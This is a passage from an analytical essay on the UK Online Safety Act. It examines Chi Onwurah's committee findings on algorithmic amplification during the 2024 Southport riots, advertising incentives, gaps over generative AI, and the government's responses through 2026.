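Wright still defends the original idea. He told the Lords committee that he had to choose between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty based on principles, and that Lorna Woods and her collaborator Will Perrin had persuaded him to choose principles. He said a list goes out of date almost as soon as it is written. He thought the structure of the Act would last.

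Damian Collins, who chaired the joint committee on the draft Bill, told the same hearing that the duty of care "rested on a series of priority legal offences", which is closer to the text of the legislation. The two accounts are partly compatible. The Act leaves companies a good deal of freedom over how to reduce a risk, as Wright wanted, but it largely fixes which risks count, and that selection of risks was the subject of Onwurah's complaint in 2019.

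Woods came closest to Onwurah's reasoning. She said the "choice architecture" of online services, the way their design steers what people see and do, is not neutral. Because companies control it, she argued, it is legitimate to make them take some responsibility for the results. She wanted to keep the current approach, partly because requiring companies to examine what they are developing helps the law keep up, and partly because companies would have less reason to comply with a law that was about to be replaced.

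Woods complains that Ofcom concentrates on measures the Act names explicitly. The Act does name algorithms, but as one area in which a company must act if doing so is proportionate. Its requirement for age checks is much more definite, so a cautious regulator will find it easier to enforce.

Collins's main dispute with Ofcom is over whether platforms have to look for illegal content, so resolving it either way would not help with lawful material. The Act's text gives him some support, since it requires proportionate measures to "prevent individuals from encountering" the most serious illegal content. He contrasted this with Canada's new online safety law, which expressly rules out a duty to scan for such content.

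Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who worked on the Bill, appeared at the same hearing. In the Hansard Society podcast episode *Beeban Kidron on how Parliament regulates Big Tech*, she asks the wider question of how Parliament can make sure that regulators deliver what legislation intended. That is a fair question about children's safety, but a bolder Ofcom would make less difference to lawful content recommended to adults, because Parliament removed the duty Ofcom would have enforced.

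Graham Smith makes a very different criticism in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a post on his internet law blog. He thinks the Act has "defectively designed foundations", which a list of repairs may never put right. He argues that people subject to a law should be able to tell in advance, with reasonable certainty, what they have to do. Users need this certainty too, he says, because a platform's attempts to comply can restrict users' freedom of expression. He expects the law to alternate between flexible duties and detailed rules as each disappoints.

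His objection would apply even more strongly to Wright's original duty. A company told to anticipate any harm, including harm from lawful speech, could not easily know when it had done enough and might remove posts to be safe. The section on proportionality gives smaller companies some relief, but it is hard to predict what will count as "proportionate".

Smith also warns against treating every service as an algorithm-driven social network. The government estimated that the Bill would cover 100,000 providers worldwide, and that 80% of the 25,000 in the UK had fewer than ten employees. Many services are forums, marketplaces or games. An open-ended duty to foresee harm would seriously burden a volunteer who runs a discussion board. It is easier to justify for a company that designs its own recommender algorithm and tests each change on millions of people. Parliament could have confined the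 duty to such companies, since the definition of a Category 1 service already depends on size and the use of a recommender.

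## Why does she say the Act fails on amplification and AI, and what is the reply?

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee began an inquiry into misinformation and algorithms in November 2024, soon after Onwurah became its chair. That summer, riots had broken out across the UK after three girls were murdered at a dance class in Southport on 29 July, while false claims spread online that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker. The committee's report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), came out on 11 July after four public hearings and more than 80 written submissions. Its two main criticisms were that the Act does nothing about platforms that promote legal but harmful posts to adults and does not deal adequately with generative AI.

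Onwurah had already made the first point under her own name in *The Online Safety Act must go further* (2025), an essay for the fact-checking charity Full Fact. She blamed the gap partly on concerns about free expression and who defines "truth".

### From advertising to the riots

The argument about amplification starts with the incentive Onwurah had described in 2020, that platforms depend on advertising and so promote whatever keeps people watching. Advertising brings in about 98% of Meta's revenue, 77% of TikTok's and 68% of X's, according to figures the committee collected. False and hateful posts often hold attention well.

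Google, Meta, TikTok and X replied that harmful posts drive advertisers away, and that they design their algorithms to show fewer such posts. Ofcom agreed that chasing engagement can cost a company revenue in the long run. Both accounts can be true, since a platform may earn money from an alarming post at first and later lose an advertiser over it. But advertisers lost one way to put pressure on platforms in 2024, when an industry alliance that tried to keep adverts away from harmful material closed after Elon Musk, X's owner, took legal action.

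After the Southport murders, false or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August 2024. An invented name for him appeared in X's list of UK trends and among TikTok's suggested searches. The committee also reported that people saw the name 420,000 times across social media, with a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion. The potential reach figure is close to useless because it is based on the followers of accounts and pages where the name appeared, whether or not they saw it. The 155 million figure is better, but it measures views rather than people, and does not separate views generated by X's algorithm from views by people who followed an account or searched for news. The trends list and suggested searches are clearer evidence of amplification because the platforms' own software promoted the name.

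The evidence on profit is weaker. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that posts by certain right-wing figures drew 38.9 million advert views on X in the week after the attack. It estimated that these views could have been worth £27,976 a day, or less than £200,000 over the week. This shows how such posts can earn money, but the sum is very small for a company of X's size. X, Meta and TikTok denied profiting from the unrest.

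Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news channel, shows how the money can reach other sites. On the day of the attack it published an article that mixed the false name with genuine police statements. Within an hour, 270 X accounts had mentioned the name in posts that drew nearly 3 million impressions. CheckMyAds, a group that investigates online advertising, thought it "likely" that Google's advertising system had helped the site earn money from the story. Google told the committee that it cut off the site's advertising income on 31 July, two days after the article appeared, but did not say how much Google or the site had made.

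### Did amplification cause the violence?

The committee said it had "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including algorithmic amplification, played a key part in driving the violence. Its evidence supports the more modest claim that the rumours spread widely, platforms promoted some of them, and rioters attacked mosques and migrants, targeting the groups the rumours blamed. The Home Office also called the online environment a significant factor in inciting violence. This evidence does not show how many rioters saw a post because an algorithm recommended it, or how many would otherwise have stayed at home.

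The violence had other causes too. People coordinated some of it in closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp, where messages reach members without a recommender algorithm. The law limited what the police could say about the suspect, and the Commons Home Affairs Committee found that the resulting lack of information allowed misinformation to grow. A witness from the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, warned the committee against blaming social media alone. He said X had carried the message, but nobody would have blamed the pigeons when pigeons carried messages. The comparison leaves out that X also selects which messages to show to many more people.

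Elsewhere in its report the committee was more cautious, saying that corporate secrecy and the difficulty of proving cause and effect made the extent of harmful amplification hard to assess. It asked the government to commission a large independent study. When Onwurah presented the report to MPs on 17 July, she also noted "the lack of real evidence" about how misinformation spreads and what effective fact-checking looks like, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025). The companies are partly to blame, since the committee wanted a detailed, up-to-date account of each one's algorithm and none provided it.

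### What would the Act have changed?

Much of the Act was not yet in force during the riots. If it had been, platforms would have had to deal with illegal posts, such as explicit calls for violence or incitement to racial hatred. But most of the false claims about the attacker's identity were legal. Calling him an asylum seeker would not have triggered the duties on illegal content, because immigration status is not a protected characteristic.

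The Act did create an offence of false communications. It applies to people who, without reasonable excuse, send a message they know to be false, intending to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. Someone who believes a rumour and passes it on does not commit this offence. Police arrested one X user under this provision after Southport, but the evidence was too weak for a charge. Ofcom told the committee that the offence "will not be easy for a company to identify". The company would have to judge what the sender knew and intended.

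Children have more protection. In its codes, Ofcom tells platforms to filter harmful content out of children's feeds or make it less prominent, but it does not list misinformation as a harm in its own right.

Representatives of Meta, TikTok and X could not say whether or how the Act would have changed their response to the riots. Baroness Jones, then the online safety minister, said it would have made a "real" and "material" difference, because Ofcom could have insisted that platforms remove illegal posts. Ofcom said companies would have faced questions about their risk assessments and crisis plans, but confirmed that Parliament had not designed the Act to tackle legal misinformation.

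The committee concluded that full enforcement would have made little difference to the spread of misleading content. This is largely right about the false name and the asylum rumour, but Baroness Jones had a reasonable point about calls for violence, which were also circulating on the major platforms. The duty on the largest platforms to enforce their own terms might also have helped. TikTok bans harmful misinformation, so Ofcom could have asked whether it was enforcing that ban. The duty is less useful at X and Meta, which have loosened their moderation policies.

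Several witnesses preferred the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms address "systemic risks", a category that can include misinformation that is legal. The platforms must consider how their recommender algorithms contribute to those risks, and in extraordinary circumstances regulators can require them to adapt the algorithms.

### The dispute over generative AI

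Generative AI played a small part in the evidence about 2024. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, ruled against leaving up two hateful images of Muslims that were probably AI-generated, and one analyst thought Channel3Now was probably using AI to gather material. The committee's case about AI was therefore mostly a forecast. The committee heard that someone could build an automated influence operation for as little as $400, and that a simple script could produce 1,000 versions of a false message.

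Ministers and Ofcom gave the committee different answers about whether the Act covers this technology. Baroness Jones said that it "does cover generative AI", because the government had designed it to be technology-neutral. Mark Bunting of Ofcom said chatbots were an area where the legal position was "not entirely clear or it is complex". (Onwurah declared at the start of the committee's hearing that she and Bunting had once worked together at Ofcom.)

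In practice, a chatbot comes under the Act in one of three ways:

- It lets users share content with one another, which makes it a user-to-user service like a social network.
- It searches more than one website, which makes it a search service.
- It produces pornography, which brings in the rules on age checks.

A chatbot that answers one person in private, using only its training, meets none of these conditions unless it generates pornography. The minister was therefore right that the Act covers some generative AI, but her answer was too broad. If someone posts an illegal AI-generated deepfake on a social network, however, the platform has the same duties as it would for a real photograph.

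The committee called this "contradiction and confusion" and asked for a law covering all generative AI platforms. The law would require companies to assess the risk of illegal, harmful or misleading output, explain their safeguards to Ofcom, handle complaints and keep harmful material from children. Covering misleading output matters because simply extending the existing Act to every chatbot would do little about false but legal answers given to adults.

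### Five principles, and Onwurah's own version

The committee based its recommendations on five principles, which it hoped would stay sound as technology changed.

| Principle | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public safety: companies and public bodies should work together against misinformation that algorithms spread | Make platforms demote fact-checked misinformation; label all AI-generated content |
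| Free and safe expression: neither government nor companies should be arbiters of truth | Restrict the spread of information only where this is necessary and proportionate |
| Responsibility: users answer for their posts, and platforms for how they spread them | Make platforms assess and report the risks of legal but harmful content; regulate the digital advertising process |
| Control: users should control their data and what they see | Give users a right to reset the data that recommender algorithms use |
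| Transparency: public authorities should be able to understand the technology | Open recommender algorithms and generative AI to authorities and independent researchers |

The first two principles are in tension, because a platform cannot demote misleading posts until somebody decides what is misleading. The committee left that decision to fact-checkers, and demoting a post restricts speech less than deleting it, which partly answers the free-speech objection Onwurah had faced in 2021.

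Speed is a harder problem. The false name reached millions of screens within hours, but the police did not publicly reject it until the next day. TikTok later told the committee that it keeps a post out of its main feed while fact-checkers assess it. This is faster, but it holds back posts that turn out to be true.

For advertising, the committee wanted a new regulator, independent of the industry, or at least wider powers for Ofcom. It also wanted identity checks on the businesses that buy and sell advertising space. An average automated campaign involves about 9,000 websites, so a brand may have little idea where its money goes.

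Onwurah presented the report to the Commons on the committee's behalf, but some of her language was stronger than the text its members had agreed. The committee warned that generative AI "could" make the next misinformation crisis more dangerous, while she said it "will". The committee called the Act "a first step", while she urged ministers to admit that it was "not fit for purpose". The committee also wrote that regulating technology alone was not enough, but she drew on her time at Ofcom to say that "regulating technology does not work".

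This last claim is overstated, since her own report recommended some fairly specific rules about technology, including permanent watermarks on AI-generated media and a prominent reset option for recommender algorithms. She also said, in reply to another MP, that WhatsApp should come under the same principles as other services, but she did not explain how a company could demote a rumour in encrypted messages it cannot read.

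### The government's response

The government and Ofcom responded on 17 October 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *3rd Special Report* (2025). They agreed with many of the committee's conclusions, but the government rejected several of the main recommendations. The news service MLex reported in *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms* (2025) that both thought the existing powers and frameworks were enough, and that both resisted new obligations for generative AI and for small but risky platforms.

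On AI, ministers repeated that the Act already regulated AI-generated content and services. They also pointed to the work of Ofcom and the government's AI Security Institute, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*. On advertising, they accepted there was a problem but promised only to keep it "under review", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026). They did not want to "unduly undermine" advertising's value to the creative industries and other businesses.

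The concern about advertising is reasonable, since many legitimate websites depend on it, but it justifies careful rules rather than no rules. The claim that existing powers are enough is weaker, given what Ofcom had told the committee about legal misinformation. Wiggin thought the response was "long on discussion" and made few commitments.

Onwurah said she was disappointed, above all by the lack of action on AI and advertising. She told PoliticsHome that the committee was "not convinced" that the Act already covered generative AI (*There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*). She called the government "complacent", and asked how anyone could stop misinformation being amplified without addressing the business model that rewards it. She also said it was "only a matter of time" before misinformation fuelled more riots. That prediction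 is hard to test, because she gave no date and riots have other causes.

Within a month, the government's position on AI looked less firm. On 12 November Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, when the Act covers a chatbot's advice. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2025), he said it covered chatbots "that involve live search and user-to-user engagement", and added that the government was reviewing the scope and had commissioned work on it. A written answer on 21 November, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), clarified that a chatbot needed only one of these features to be covered, which his "and" had left unclear.

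### The dispute in 2026

On 24 March 2026, Onwurah's committee questioned X, TikTok, Meta and Google again, and she asked each company whether it carried more misinformation than a year earlier (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). None gave a figure. X said the answer depended on the definition, Google said its AI products had become more accurate, and TikTok and Meta offered to follow up.

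TikTok said it had found 99.3% of the rule-breaking content it removed in one quarter before any user reported it. That figure covers only the content TikTok removed, not what it missed. Onwurah made a similar objection when Meta said it was getting better at finding misinformation. She wanted to know how much remained for the public to see.

At the same hearing, committee member Freddie van Mierlo said he had found numerous videos that morning explaining how to use Grok, the chatbot available on X, to create nude images of young girls. TikTok's representative offered to have examples removed, but was less definite about whether its rules banned the instructions themselves. Parliament had already legislated in 2025 against creating, or asking someone to create, fake intimate images of adults. The committee also wanted duties on the companies whose AI produces such images, in addition to criminal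 penalties for the people who make them.

In a statement on 2 March, *“Growing up in the Online World” Consultation* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, invited views on how to protect children better online. Onwurah replied for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 29 April in a letter, *Consultation on “Growing up in the online world”* (2026). She complained that ministers had accepted almost all of the 2025 conclusions but "almost none" of the recommendations, and urged them to think again.

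She was now more precise about AI. The letter identified chatbots that use "closed databases" as the gap in the Act, and said the Act would have to be amended to cover them. It proposed that new rules apply to any service where people can post comments or interact directly with a person or an AI. This would remove the need to ask whether a chatbot searches the web.

The letter also compared social media to toys, whose makers must meet safety standards before selling them. In a press comment quoted in Digital Watch's *UK committee urges stronger online safety protections*, Onwurah said any other consumer product that caused such harm would have "been recalled or changed". The comparison works for features that a company designs and can test, such as infinite scrolling. It works less well for misinformation, because a platform cannot inspect everything its users will post in advance, though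 it can test how its algorithm treats their posts. Meta had told the committee that demoting a post could cut engagement with it by 80–90%.

The letter was vaguer when it said that algorithms used in Britain should "reflect UK values". It did not say who would define those values, and the idea is in some tension with the principle that the government should not decide what is true.

New legislation did not follow immediately. In May, according to Westminster Brief, an MP complained in the Commons that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, contained no new online safety law. In her *June progress statement* (2026), a letter to Ofcom, Kendall announced bans on social media services for under-16s and on chatbots offering sexually explicit content to under-18s. She also planned to stop under-16s from livestreaming and strangers from contacting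 them in places such as online games. She intended to put the regulations before Parliament by the end of the year.

These measures go well beyond what the government had offered in October 2025, and with the chatbot ban it concedes that AI needed some specific rules. But they protect children, mostly by limiting access, and leave the gaps for adults unchanged.

Ofcom has done more on emergencies. It planned to consult on crisis protocols, which would set out what platforms should do during events like the 2024 riots. The committee welcomed the plan and asked that the protocols address misinformation directly. Ofcom has since published its response to the consultation, PoliticsHome reports. A protocol could make companies react faster to illegal posts, but it cannot create a duty to act on legal misinformation.
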